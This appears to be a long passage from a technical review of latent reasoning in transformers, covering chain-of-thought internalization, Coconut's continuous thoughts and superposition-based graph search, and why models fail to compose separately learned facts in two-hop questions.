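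In the parity problem, a model sees n bits and must say whether the number of ones in a secret set of k positions is odd. A transformer can compute this in one pass, but standard gradient-based training on answers alone cannot find the secret set with a practical number of examples. Written steps make the set much easier to find, because each one gives the parity of only part of it. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove that removing the steps in stages preserves this advantage. The number of examples grows only polynomially with n, and the trained model answers in a single pass. Their schedule removes a whole level of the calculation at once, so a set of 64 positions takes 6 stages instead of the 63 needed to remove one step at a time.

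Tsilivis and colleagues prove a related result for a one-layer model. Both proofs greatly simplify the transformer. For example, attention depends only on position, and the researchers fix in advance the part of the network that turns sums into parities. Within those limits, the proofs show that a model can need written steps to learn a task and then perform it without them.

### Fixed lengths and unfamiliar inputs

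These results don't show that an internalized model can handle longer problems than it was trained on. The proofs and the multiplication experiments both concern inputs of a fixed length. *Internalize CoT Step by Step*, the code repository for Deng and colleagues' paper, confirms that they trained a separate model for each number of digits. Memorization cannot explain the 99% accuracy on nine-digit problems, because there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of nine-digit numbers and the model trained on 808,000. But that model was trained and tested only on nine-digit problems. The repository also describes a demonstration model that handles several lengths, but that model was trained on a mixture of lengths, and the repository gives no results for lengths outside the mixture.

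A ten-digit problem would be new to the model in more than length, because GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position in the text, and an extra digit in the first number would shift the multiplication sign and the whole second number to different positions. There appears to be no published test of a stepwise-internalized model on numbers or chains longer than those it was trained on, or on combining facts it had learned only separately.

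The nearest evidence comes from Tsilivis and colleagues' remainder task, which changed the inputs but not their length. Every number was equally likely in the training lists, while larger numbers were more common in the shifted test lists. The researchers trained four-layer models on lists of 15, 20 or 25 numbers, with 30 runs for each setting, and counted a run as successful if accuracy exceeded 95%. Models that wrote their steps succeeded about as often on the shifted lists as on the familiar ones. Internalized models often scored perfectly on familiar lists, but far fewer passed the shifted test. In the runs the researchers tracked through training, accuracy on shifted lists declined as they removed more of the steps.

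A calculation for n = 3 suggests why. Each number is 0, 1 or 2, so a training list of 25 numbers adds up to 25 on average, and fewer than one list in a thousand reaches 40. In the shifted test, the average total is 40. A model that writes its steps doesn't need the total. At each step it adds one number to the current remainder, which is also 0, 1 or 2, and all nine combinations are common in both training and test lists. An internalized model has to get from 25 numbers to one remainder with very little room for intermediate results. If it relies partly on the total, its training will have included almost no examples with totals around 40. Tsilivis and colleagues propose a similar explanation, that the network has to apply the remainder operation to many numbers at once and may not learn to do so reliably from evenly distributed lists.

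This shift is milder than depth extrapolation or systematic generalization, since the rule, the symbols and the length of the list all stay the same. An internalized model that fails here seems unlikely to generalize to longer lists. However, these were small networks trained from scratch on one kind of task, and adding layers improved accuracy on the shifted lists for n = 2.

A different kind of network can generalize to longer numbers in multiplication. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that multiplication is hard because the digits are written in a line, not because distant digits affect one another. Wei arranged the products of individual binary digits in a grid and trained a network with 321 parameters to update each cell from its immediate neighbours. After training on numbers of two to six bits, the network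 made no errors on any length tested, up to 4,096 bits.

Wei's network shares two useful properties with written steps. It repeats its update for as long as the problem requires, about n + 2 times for n bits, and it rounds every cell to a whole number after each update, so small errors cannot build up. An internalized transformer gets extra passes only by generating the digits of its answer. But Wei built in much of the method by supplying the digit products and training on correct intermediate states. Repetition alone was also not enough, because transformers with the same grid and training learned the single update perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids.

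Tsilivis and colleagues also tried a compromise that kept the steps in training by mixing examples from every stage of removal. They added a token to each question to indicate how much to write. The resulting model could answer directly or write out the full chain, as requested. It did better on shifted lists when it wrote the full chain, an ability that the models trained by gradual removal did not recover.

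## Replacing words with continuous thoughts

A model that has internalized its reasoning steps answers in an ordinary forward pass, so it loses the extra passes that writing out the steps provided. Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought, keeps those extra passes but replaces the written words with continuous thoughts. Hao and colleagues describe it in a paper last revised in November 2025.

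Hao and colleagues argue for vectors on the grounds that writing a word commits a model to one option. If the model assigns 40% probability to one step and 35% to another, the text records only the first. A vector of several hundred numbers can represent both, so the model can delay the decision until it has worked out where each option leads. They also cite brain-imaging studies in which the human language network stayed largely inactive during reasoning tasks. These studies make reasoning without words plausible in people, but they are weak evidence about transformers.

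### How Coconut works

Coconut uses the top layer's output vector at the last position as the next input, where an ordinary model would use the embedding of the token it picked. This is possible because the two vectors have the same number of dimensions. A special marker after the question switches the model into this mode, and another switches it back to generating words.

Ordinary language training does not prepare a model to read its own top-layer vectors, so Hao and colleagues train it to do so in stages, following the stepwise internalization of Deng and colleagues. The model first learns to write out every step. At stage k, k × c continuous thoughts replace the first k steps in the training text, where c is the number of thoughts per step. The table shows the stages with c = 1 for the question "Is Tom a lum or a tiv?"

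| Stage | Continuous thoughts | Steps still in words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Tom is a wug. Every wug is a zorp. Every zorp is a lum. |
| 1 | 1 | Every wug is a zorp. Every zorp is a lum. |
| 2 | 2 | Every zorp is a lum. |
| 3 | 3 | none |

If x is the question, s₁ to sₘ are the written steps and y is the answer, the loss at stage k is

−log P(sₖ₊₁, …, sₘ, y | x, h₁, …, hₖ꜀)

This loss is masked to cover only the remaining words, so the model has no target for what a thought should contain. At stage 1, the thought only has to make the rest of the text easier to predict, even if it doesn't encode "Tom is a wug". Training adjusts the thought by passing gradients back through the vector. Hao and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the model may find a better intermediate state than the sentence a person would write.

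Continuous thoughts slow training. A transformer can process all the words of a training text in parallel, but each continuous thought depends on the one before, so n thoughts take n + 1 passes in sequence.

When the model is in use, it needs a rule for when to stop thinking and answer. Hao and colleagues tried a fixed number of thoughts and a classifier that decided based on the thoughts. The two worked about equally well, so they used the fixed number, which was six in their main experiments whether a question took two steps or six.

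### A task that requires search

To test whether vectors help with planning, Hao and colleagues built a dataset called ProsQA (Proof with Search Question-Answering). Each question lists statements about invented categories and then asks which of two categories a named individual belongs to. The statements form a directed graph, in which categories and individuals are nodes and "every wug is a zorp" is an arrow from wug to zorp. Following the arrows from the individual can lead to only one of the two candidate categories, so a guess has a 50% chance of being right. The graphs have 23 nodes and 36 arrows on average, and the shortest route to the answer averages 3.8 steps.

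Suppose the question about Tom comes with these statements: Tom is a dax. Tom is a wug. Every dax is a fep. Every dax is a blick. Every wug is a zorp. Every zorp is a lum. Every gorp is a tiv. A greedy reasoner follows one applicable statement at a time, while breadth-first search follows every applicable one at once.

| Step | Greedy choice | Breadth-first search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | dax | dax, wug |
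| 2 | fep | fep, blick, zorp |
| 3 | stuck | lum |

Both statements about Tom are true, so a model has to look three steps ahead to choose the one that leads to "lum". If it writes "Tom is a dax", it soon reaches a category with no outgoing arrows, and it has seen no examples of backing out because its training chains contain only correct routes. Hao and colleagues found that models trained on written steps often invented a statement at this point or ended at an irrelevant category. In one of their examples, the model got stuck and wrote "Every yumpus is a rempus", which was not in the question.

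This failure comes partly from the training chains. A model could instead learn to work backwards from the candidates. In the small graph above, only zorps lead to "lum" and only wugs lead to "zorp", so a backward search never branches.

Hao and colleagues looked for breadth-first search in Coconut by making the model switch to words after k thoughts and recording the probability it gave to each possible next category. In one question, the most probable category after one thought was "lempus", at 0.33. After two thoughts it was "rorpus", at 0.87, which was reachable through "grimpus" but not through "lempus", so a greedy reasoner would have missed it by following "lempus". Across the test set, the model spread its probability over several categories after the first thought and concentrated it more after the second. Using more thoughts before switching to words raised accuracy and reduced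 invented statements. The model also separated right from wrong categories more reliably when they were near the end of a route, which would explain why more thoughts help.

These probabilities show that the model had not settled on one route. They are weaker evidence that it extended several routes in parallel, because an ordinary model that is unsure of its next word also spreads its probability over several options.

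### One vector for many nodes

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, worked out how a transformer could do this kind of search. In their construction, each node v has its own vector uᵥ, and all these vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Let V꜀ be the set of nodes reachable from the start within c steps. The c-th thought is then

(1/√|V꜀|) × (the sum of uᵥ over all v in V꜀)

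They call this a superposition. For Tom, the first thought is the sum of the vectors for Tom, dax and wug, divided by √3. The second is the sum of those three vectors and the vectors for fep, blick and zorp, divided by √6.

Two layers are enough to compute each thought from the previous one. The first layer copies the two nodes of each arrow into the position that marks the end of that statement. In the second, the current thought attends to every statement whose starting node is already in the sum and adds the node its arrow points to. A final operation removes small stray contributions and makes the weights equal again. To answer, the model compares the last thought with the two candidates. After three thoughts, the sum contains seven nodes, including "lum" but not "tiv", so its overlap with "lum" is 1/√7, or about 0.38, and its overlap with "tiv" is zero.

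The number of thoughts needed depends on the graph's diameter D, the largest distance in edges between any two connected nodes. Zhu and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can solve the problem with about D continuous thoughts. The best known result for a constant-depth transformer that writes its steps uses on the order of n² steps, where n is the number of nodes. With 100 nodes and a diameter of 5, that is roughly 5 thoughts against about 10,000 written tokens. But nobody has proved that so many written steps are necessary, and Zhu and colleagues list this as an open problem. Their construction also needs vectors whose width grows with the vocabulary.

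*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* extends the comparison to any calculation that can be drawn as a graph of operations. The number of latent steps needs to grow only with the depth of the graph, while the number of written steps grows with its total size. But the latent model in the proof needs more parameters as the graph gets larger. The paper also proves that written steps have an advantage in approximate counting and random sampling, where a model benefits from choosing its tokens at random.

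A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. Zhu and colleagues tested this by training a two-layer transformer from scratch on ProsQA questions with three or four steps. With continuous thoughts, it answered almost every question correctly. With written steps, the same network solved about 75%, and a 12-layer network solved 83%. The second layer attended mostly to arrows leaving nodes the search had already reached, as the theory predicts. The thoughts also overlapped most with the nodes reached most recently, especially those on the correct route. The model still learned the task and searched in a similar way when the researchers replaced the correct next node in the training data with a random node at the same distance from the start.

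A model trained on single routes still learns to follow several, and *Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on a simplified two-layer model. Finding the nodes one step away is much easier to learn than planning a whole route, and a model that can keep all those nodes does not need to plan. The balance between routes depends on how strongly a thought attends to arrows that start from nodes it contains. If this strength kept growing during training, nodes with many incoming arrows would crowd out the others. The paper proves that with continuous thoughts the strength rises and then levels off, so several routes keep comparable weights.

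It is doubtful how far this applies to Coconut itself, because Hao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, which had already learned to predict text. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, found signs of superposition only in models trained from scratch, and their fine-tuned GPT-2 was just as accurate on ProsQA when they removed its continuous thoughts. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) takes a middle position, reporting that one vector can hold several candidates but that the model drops some routes before exploring them properly, so the process is not strictly breadth-first.

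### Results on three datasets

Hao and colleagues compared Coconut with other ways of training GPT-2 on GSM8K, ProsQA and ProntoQA. ProntoQA is an earlier set of true-or-false logic questions with fewer distracting branches than ProsQA. The GSM8K figure for stepwise internalization comes from Deng and colleagues.

| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
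| Written steps | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Stepwise internalization | 30.0% | 99.8% | 98.2% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |

On ProsQA, Coconut beat written steps by almost 20 percentage points. On GSM8K, it was about 9 points behind written steps and 4 points ahead of internalization. It was roughly three times as fast as written steps on both. On GSM8K, for example, it took 0.09 seconds per problem instead of 0.26.

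The ProsQA comparison depends heavily on the poor performance of written steps, which did barely better than answering directly. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the same task and got 85.3% with written steps and 99.0% with Coconut. For SmolLM2-1.7B, a newer and larger model, the figures were 98.3% and 100%. Small models evidently struggle to plan a route in words, but the larger model mostly does not.

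Why would vectors help on ProsQA and fall short on GSM8K? Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, attribute both results to how firmly a model commits at each step. Writing a token discards small errors, which suits arithmetic, but it also discards the alternatives, which hurts search. A continuous thought keeps both. If each step adds random noise with variance σ² to every one of a vector's d components, and one pass multiplies existing errors by L, the expected squared error after M thoughts is

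dσ² × (1 − L²ᴹ)/(1 − L²)

With L = 1.1, the error after 6 thoughts is about 10 times that of a single step, and after 20 thoughts it is about 211 times. With L = 0.9, it levels off at about 5 times. So the theory predicts large errors on long calculations only if the model amplifies its errors, and we can't tell from the formula alone whether Coconut does.

This account also does not easily explain the third row of the table, where an internalized model solved 98.2% of ProsQA without any continuous thoughts in which to keep alternatives open.

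### Separating the thoughts from the curriculum

Unlike answer-only training, Coconut uses continuous thoughts and a staged curriculum that begins with written steps. Hao and colleagues trained versions with only one of these, and other versions with pause tokens in place of the thoughts. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) points out that pause tokens under the same curriculum are a useful control, because they keep the extra positions and the training schedule but remove the feedback from one thought to the next. The table groups the results by what the model had between question and answer, and by whether it went through the curriculum.

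| Between question and answer | GSM8K, no curriculum | GSM8K, curriculum | ProsQA, no curriculum | ProsQA, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.5% | 21.6% | 76.7% | 95.5% |
| Pause tokens | 16.4% | 24.1% | 75.9% | 96.6% |
| Continuous thoughts | 14.4% | 34.1% | 76.1% | 97.0% |

On ProsQA, the curriculum raised accuracy by about 20 points regardless of what the model had between question and answer. With the curriculum, continuous thoughts were only 0.4 points better than pause tokens, which is within the variation between runs. Nearly all of the gain over written steps therefore seems to come from the curriculum. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that other versions also did well on the two logic datasets, and suggest that the amount of computation did not limit the models there.

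This considerably weakens the breadth-first interpretation. Since pause tokens carry no results forward, a model that uses them cannot build up a search one thought at a time. It may still search within its 12 layers, which is plausible when most routes have about four steps. If GPT-2 can find the answer that way, its success with continuous thoughts is not evidence that it uses them to search.

GSM8K provides better evidence that continuous thoughts help. Among models trained with the curriculum, those using continuous thoughts were 10 points more accurate than those using pause tokens, and accuracy rose as Hao and colleagues increased the number of thoughts per step from zero to one and then two. When they converted the first thought into words, it often corresponded to an intermediate number in the calculation. Yet stepwise internalization reached 30.0% without continuous thoughts, compared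 with 21.6% for Coconut's curriculum without them. Deng and colleagues removed one token at a time, while Coconut removes a whole step, and Hao and colleagues suggest that the finer schedule makes training easier. None of these experiments combined that schedule with continuous thoughts, so part of the 10-point gain might disappear if both versions were trained with it.

Adding more thoughts eventually stopped helping. With three per step, accuracy fell slightly and training became unstable. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) likewise reports that Coconut's accuracy stayed between 31% and 34% as the number of thoughts rose from 6 to 21. Coconut also helped larger models less. On GSM8K, with one thought per step, it raised Llama 3.2-3B's accuracy from 26.0% to 31.7% but Llama 3-8B's only from 42.2% to 43.6%. Hao and colleagues suspect that extensive training on text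 makes it harder for a model to switch to reasoning in vectors.

### Whether thoughts need written steps to learn from

Without the curriculum, training with continuous thoughts did no better than answer-only training on any of the three datasets, and accuracy on ProntoQA fell to 52.4%, close to guessing. Hao and colleagues conclude that a model still needs guidance to learn latent reasoning.

Gu and Fu (2026), in *Emergence of Frontier Superposition*, give a reason for this in a simplified model of graph search. When training corrects only the final vector, the training signal weakens with each step it passes back through, and it weakens faster when the graph branches more. They prove that training then stalls before the superposition forms. In a three-step search, the final vector's similarity to the ideal one (where 1 is a perfect match) reached 0.37 when they corrected only the final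 vector and 0.69 when they corrected every step, close to the predicted 0.35 and 0.71.

The guidance can come from a teacher that writes its steps. In CODI, as *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes it, a model with continuous thoughts learns to match the teacher's hidden states. The guidance can also come without written steps. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, Gatmiry, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers alone and made the problems harder in stages. The model first learns problems it can solve with no thoughts. Its top-layer vector then becomes the first thought for slightly harder problems, and so on. At every stage the answer corrects the newest thought, so the training signal never has to travel far.

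One experiment tested a one-layer transformer on the parity problem. The model stayed almost perfect when it gained a new thought at each stage, but without thoughts it got steadily worse on the same sequence of problems as the secret set of bits grew. The curriculum alone was enough on ProsQA but not here, probably because one layer leaves much less room for hidden computation than GPT-2's twelve. On graph reachability and multi-digit addition, the method also matched or beat continuous-thought training that used intermediate supervision.

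When the question listed the possible answers, models learned to copy one without doing the calculation, and training stalled. Gatmiry and colleagues prevented this by hiding the options in some training questions. Every ProsQA question also names two candidate answers, so it may allow a similar shortcut.

### New questions of a familiar kind

All of Coconut's results come from in-distribution tests. The ProsQA test questions are new, but they come from the same procedure as the training questions, with similar graphs and routes of at most six steps. For GSM8K, the model trained on synthetic problems of the same kind as the test problems. ProsQA also includes every necessary fact in the question, so a model never has to recall a fact like "Bob's wife is Carol" from its weights. High accuracy on ProsQA therefore doesn't show whether a model can combine facts it learned separately.

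The superposition theory predicts that a model that has learned the procedure should solve routes longer than any in its training data when it gets more thoughts. In Zhu and colleagues' construction, the same weights work for every graph up to a maximum size, provided that the model has enough thoughts to cover the distance. There is no reason to expect the same improvement if the model has instead learned to find short routes within its layers, or to pick the likelier candidate from surface features of the question.

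## Facts never combined in training: where ordinary transformers fail

Hidden reasoning is harder when the question doesn't supply the facts, because the model has to find each one in its weights when it needs it. To study this, Wang and colleagues designed their invented world so that they knew which facts a model had seen combined and which it had seen only separately.

### An invented world with facts held back

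The world contains 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 of these relations, each linking it to a random entity, for a total of 40,000 atomic facts. The training data contained all of these facts as single statements, plus a random sample of two-hop questions, which combine two facts. Wang and colleagues excluded 5% of the facts, about 2,000, from these questions and built them only from the other 38,000. Each question is a sequence of three tokens, such as "Alice, son, wife", and the model has to produce "Carol". The names are meaningless symbols and the facts are random, so the model can't use general knowledge to guess the answer.

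Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer on these data from scratch. It eventually passed the in-distribution test through grokking, but its accuracy on questions that combined two held-back facts stayed at zero. They continued training to 2 million steps, over 140 times as long as the model had needed to fit the training data, and saw no improvement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues got the same result after training a similar model for 3.5 million steps (*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, 2026).

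The model can therefore learn that Alice's son is Bob and that Bob's wife is Carol, combine such facts about other families, and still fail to name the wife of Alice's son. Larger models learned in fewer training steps but failed in the same way. Models that read each name as two tokens, like a first name and a surname, also failed. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports the same failure in pretrained models fine-tuned on invented facts, so it is not limited to models trained from scratch.

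### How many combined questions the model needs

How long the model takes to pass the in-distribution test depends mainly on the ratio

φ = (combined questions in the training data) / (atomic facts available for combining)

In the main experiment the ratio φ was 7.2, so the model trained on about 274,000 combined questions. Each of the 38,000 available facts leads to an entity with about 19 available facts of its own, so roughly 722,000 such questions were possible, and the model saw 38% of them. At a ratio of 18, where the delay almost disappeared, the training data covered about 95%. The model's quick success there is less impressive because it had so few combinations left to work out.

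More data at the same ratio did not help. Wang and colleagues kept φ at 9 and added entities, which gave the model more facts and questions, but the relative delay between fitting the training data and passing the test hardly changed.

The competition between memorizing and combining would explain this. At a ratio of 7.2, a model that memorizes stores 40,000 facts and 274,000 answers, or about 314,000 entries. A model that combines needs 40,000 facts in its lower layers and a second copy of at most 38,000 in its upper layers, or 78,000 entries. A higher ratio increases the storage needed for memorizing but barely affects the storage needed for combining. Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the weight decay, a training setting that continually shrinks the weights and so favours solutions that need less storage. As expected, stronger weight decay made grokking happen sooner.

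The same reasoning explains why the model fails on the held-back facts. Storing a second copy of them in its upper layers would take up space without improving the answer to any training question, so nothing in training encourages it. Accuracy on the held-back facts stayed at zero at every ratio the researchers tried.

Ordinary text may also contain far fewer combinations than the training data in these experiments. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that the ratio is about 0.5 in 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of real-world multi-hop questions.

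### Looking inside the model

Wang and colleagues used two techniques to find out how the model combines facts. One, the logit lens, converts a hidden vector from a lower layer into a score for each token, as a transformer normally does only with its top-layer vector. If "Bob" gets the highest score, researchers can read Bob from the vector, although the model may not be using that information.

Causal tracing tests whether the model uses a vector. The researchers run the model on "Alice, son, wife" and save its hidden vectors. They change one token so that the answer changes, for example "son" to "employer", and save the vectors from that run. They then repeat the original run with one vector replaced with the matching vector from the changed run. If the answer changes, the model was relying on that vector. The proportion of questions for which this happens measures how strongly the vector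 influences the answer.

Applying both techniques to 300 training questions showed where in the text each of the two lookups takes place. The model retrieves Bob at the position of the token "son", while the vector at the position of "wife" still represents "wife" at layer 5. Layers 6 to 8 then combine the two.

The researchers also saw this mechanism develop. When the model had just fitted its training data, they could already read Bob at layer 5, but swapping that vector had very little effect on the answer. The model was probably still recalling memorized answers to whole questions. As training continued, swapping the vector affected the answer much more, which suggests the upper layers were gradually learning to do the second lookup.

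But long training doesn't always produce this mechanism. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) studied transformers that share weights between layers and reports that a model can grok without acquiring the mechanism and can acquire it without grokking.

### Where the failing question goes wrong

Suppose the researchers held back both facts about Alice's family. The table compares how the model handles the single fact "Bob, wife", which it has learned, and the combined question, which it gets wrong.

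| Layers | "Bob, wife" | "Alice, son, wife" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Look up Bob's wife and find Carol | Look up Alice's son and find Bob; keep "wife" for later |
| 6 to 8 | Pass Carol on to the output | Need to look up Bob's wife, but have no copy of that fact |

The model's processing of the combined question goes wrong only after layer 5. Wang and colleagues checked that the layer-5 vectors represented the bridge entity and the second relation for held-back facts too. The model has learned who Bob's wife is, but it stores that fact in layers that the computation has already passed through by the time the model identifies Bob.

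Zhang and colleagues tested this account in two ways. They first tried to predict the model's final vector from its layer-5 vector with a single matrix multiplication. This worked almost perfectly for single facts, which suggests that the upper layers do little more than convert a finished answer into the right form for output. It worked much less well for combined questions. They then blocked attention in layers 6 to 8, so the last position could no longer fetch information about the entity it needed. The model still answered most single-fact questions correctly, but its accuracy on combined questions fell almost to zero. Training on "Bob, wife, Carol" therefore gives the upper layers hardly any practice at looking up Bob's wife.

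The researchers also trained the upper layers directly on the held-back facts. For example, they fed hidden vectors for Bob and "wife" into layer 6 and trained layers 6 to 8 to produce Carol. Accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially, even though the model had seen no new combined questions. This is the strongest evidence for the account, because the training changes only which facts the upper layers store.

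Other evidence points the same way. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, removed the failure by also showing the model every single fact in the position of a second lookup, and Wang and colleagues reduced it by making the lower and upper layers share weights. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, measured how much models of different sizes could learn. Their results suggest that a model has to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions directly, but only once if it writes the steps. However, their trained probes on the hidden vectors did not support this, so the evidence for two literal copies is mostly indirect.

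### New facts can come first but not second

Wang and colleagues tested questions in which both facts were held back, so their result doesn't show which of the two causes the trouble. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, separated the possibilities in a world of the same size. Zhang and colleagues later ran the same four tests, with these results for an ordinary transformer:

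| "Alice's son is Bob" | "Bob's wife is Carol" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Used in combinations | Used in combinations | 100% |
| Held back | Used in combinations | over 80% |
| Used in combinations | Held back | near zero |
| Held back | Held back | near zero |

The model can handle a held-back fact about Alice because it looks that fact up in its lower layers, which store every fact. It also computes the vector at each token from only that token and the ones before it. "Alice, son, wife" starts with the same two tokens as the single statement "Alice, son, Bob", so the vector at "son" is identical in both. The model therefore already learned to find the bridge, Bob, when it learned the single statement.

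The upper layers then have to recognize Bob. They were trained to look up Bob's wife, but in questions that reached Bob through other facts, such as "the wife of Dan's brother". In Ye and colleagues' experiment, the vectors for Bob at first depended on which fact had led to him. Vectors from facts that were combined in training became similar first, as the model began to pass the in-distribution test. Vectors from held-back facts became similar to these later, and accuracy on questions that began with a held-back fact rose at the same time.

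This partial success appeared when 80% of the atomic facts were available for combining, but not when 50% or 30% were. It also disappeared when Ye and colleagues removed the standalone statements of the facts used in combinations. They regard it as a side effect of similar vectors, not real generalization. That seems a little harsh, since the model does answer new questions correctly, but the ability is clearly fragile.

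A more targeted experiment by Ye and colleagues explains the failures in the lower half of the table. They included some facts in training on their own and at the start of a chain, but never at the end of one. A model might see "Bob's wife is Carol" and a question about the employer of Bob's wife, but no question in which it had to identify Bob before looking up his wife. It still failed on "the wife of Alice's son", where the son is Bob, while its performance on other questions was unaffected. So the model has to have used a fact at the stage where the new question needs it, not just somewhere in a chain. Facts that appeared more often at the end of training chains also became usable there sooner.

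The researchers found the same pattern with three-hop questions in a smaller world. Among questions with held-back facts, the model learned to answer only those where the held-back fact came first.

### Being able to read "Bob" is not enough

Ye and colleagues found that being able to read the bridge entity from a model's hidden vectors with the logit lens is not a reliable sign that the model is reasoning. While the model was still memorizing and could answer hardly any new questions, the logit lens correctly identified the bridge at layer 5 in 92% of cases for facts used in combinations.

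A similar mismatch appeared later, when the model could answer new questions built from familiar facts but still failed if the fact about Alice was held back. The logit lens recovered the bridge from 81% of the vectors that came from held-back facts. When the researchers put these vectors into other questions and let the remaining layers process them before reading the result, the figure was 98.6%. The vectors contained the information about Bob, but not yet in a form the upper layers could use for the next lookup.

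A model can also use a bridge that can't be decoded with the logit lens. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues removed every standalone statement of the facts used in the combined questions, but kept the combined questions and the held-back facts. Early in training, the model could answer "Bob" when given just "Alice, son", though no training example stated that fact. It later lost this ability but kept getting better at the combined questions. It had apparently found a way to represent Bob that worked for the next lookup but no longer translated into the word "Bob".

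Similar vectors for the same entity are a better sign, but they aren't sufficient either. When Ye and colleagues repeated the training with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much larger model, the vectors became similar early, but accuracy on new combinations of familiar facts improved only later. After the model had learned to represent Bob consistently, it still had to learn how to use that representation.

### Why comparison questions generalize

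Wang and colleagues found that the same kind of transformer could combine held-back facts when the question was a comparison. They created 1,000 entities with 20 attributes, such as age, and gave each attribute one of 20 possible values. A question such as "age, Alice, Dan" asks whether Alice is younger than, older than or the same age as Dan. They kept 10% of the facts out of the comparison questions used in training. The model again generalized only through grokking, but this time it succeeded on the held-back facts as well as the others.

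Comparison differs in that neither lookup depends on the other's result. The model finds Alice's age at the position of "Alice" and Dan's age at the position of "Dan", both in the lower layers, which store all the single facts. The upper layers just have to compare the two values. There are only 400 possible pairs of values, and comparisons of other people give the model many examples of them, so it doesn't matter that the facts about Alice's and Dan's ages never appeared in a comparison.

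Ordinary transformers can therefore combine facts they learned separately, but they fail when one lookup needs the result of another, because they then have to find the second fact in layers where they may never have stored it. An average score on a benchmark that mixes comparisons with chained questions could hide this difference.

### A search through thousands of facts

Wang and colleagues also built a harder comparison task to show what a model can do with knowledge in its weights. This time, the training data gave no ages for some people, only comparisons with others. Suppose Alice is younger than Eve, who is 10, and Dan is older than Frank, who is 12. To prove that Alice is younger than Dan, a model has to find Eve and Frank. Each person in a question appeared in more than 50 facts on average, and each linking person, like Eve or Frank, in more than 900. The wording of the question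 gave no clue about which facts were relevant.

The researchers trained a transformer on 563,000 facts and comparisons, continuing long after it had fit them. They also gave the facts in ordinary sentences to GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two leading models of early 2024. The roughly 28,000 facts per attribute were too many to fit in GPT-4-Turbo's context window, so it received a selection of about 5,400 that included everything needed for the answer. They tested Gemini with both the full set and the selection. Guessing among the three possible answers would score 33.3%.

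| Model | Answers directly | Writes steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, selected facts | 33.3% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, all facts | 28.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, selected facts | 37.3% | 12.0% |
| Transformer trained on the facts | 99.3% | – |

Gemini did worse when it wrote out its steps, mainly because it often searched for a while and then concluded that the answer could not be determined. Most of the written arguments that reached the right answer contained invented facts or logical errors.

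During training, the transformer inferred most of the unstated ages from the many comparisons. For example, if Alice is older than someone aged 8 and younger than someone aged 10, she must be 9. Once the model had inferred Alice's and Dan's ages, it could compare them as it did in the simpler task, without searching for Eve and Frank.

This was a striking result in 2024, but it is weak evidence about how hidden and written steps compare. The transformer had trained at length on these facts and this kind of question, while the other models had to read thousands of sentences and find the method themselves. The two prompted models are also long out of date, since they predate models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length in writing. A model that can run code could also solve the task with a short program. The result still matters because it shows that a transformer can draw useful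 conclusions from its training data without writing them down, if it has enough training and the task has the right structure.

### What changes when the model writes "Bob"

Yao and colleagues trained models to write the bridge entity when answering chained questions, and these models could combine held-back facts. Their results can be compared directly with Wang and colleagues' because both studies used the same kind of world and 95:5 split.

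Writing "Bob" may help because it reduces the rest of the problem to a one-hop question, although in this experiment that question is only partly familiar. The model learned the single fact as "Bob, wife, Carol", but after writing "Bob" it must continue the text "Alice, son, wife, Bob" with "Carol". The relation now comes before the entity, and two other tokens come before both. Causal tracing showed that the model used only "wife" and "Bob" at this stage. It had evidently learned from other questions that the order makes no difference, and it applied this to facts it had never seen in that order.

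The wording of the step was therefore new, but "Bob" entered at the first layer, so the model could use all its layers to look up Bob's wife. This suggests that written steps help partly by returning the intermediate result to the layers that store the facts, and that the step doesn't have to match a training example exactly.

Without written steps, a higher ratio of combined questions to atomic facts made the model generalize sooner. With written steps, the model could generalize sooner at a lower ratio, as long as it still saw enough examples to learn the pattern. Yao and colleagues think this is because the model memorizes the training set before it begins to learn the rule, and a larger set takes longer to memorize.

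Their models wrote the bridge both in training and in use, so the experiment doesn't test internalized reasoning. We can still predict the result of such a test from the account of facts stored at the wrong depth. Suppose a model learns to write "Bob" and its trainers then gradually remove that step from the training questions. The upper layers will have to learn the second lookup for the facts in those questions, but they will get no practice with held-back facts. When the model has to answer in one pass, it should fail on the held-back facts, just as a model trained only on answers does.

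Continuous thoughts could avoid this problem, but only if the lower layers can process the returning vector as Bob. Zhang and colleagues compared the bridge vector at layer 5 of their ordinary transformer with the vector for the same entity at layer 1, when the model reads it as a token. Their cosine similarity was −0.003, on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. Feeding the layer 5 vector back to the first layer would therefore probably not retrieve Bob's wife unless training also made the two vectors more similar.

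## Whether recurrence or different training data repairs hidden composition

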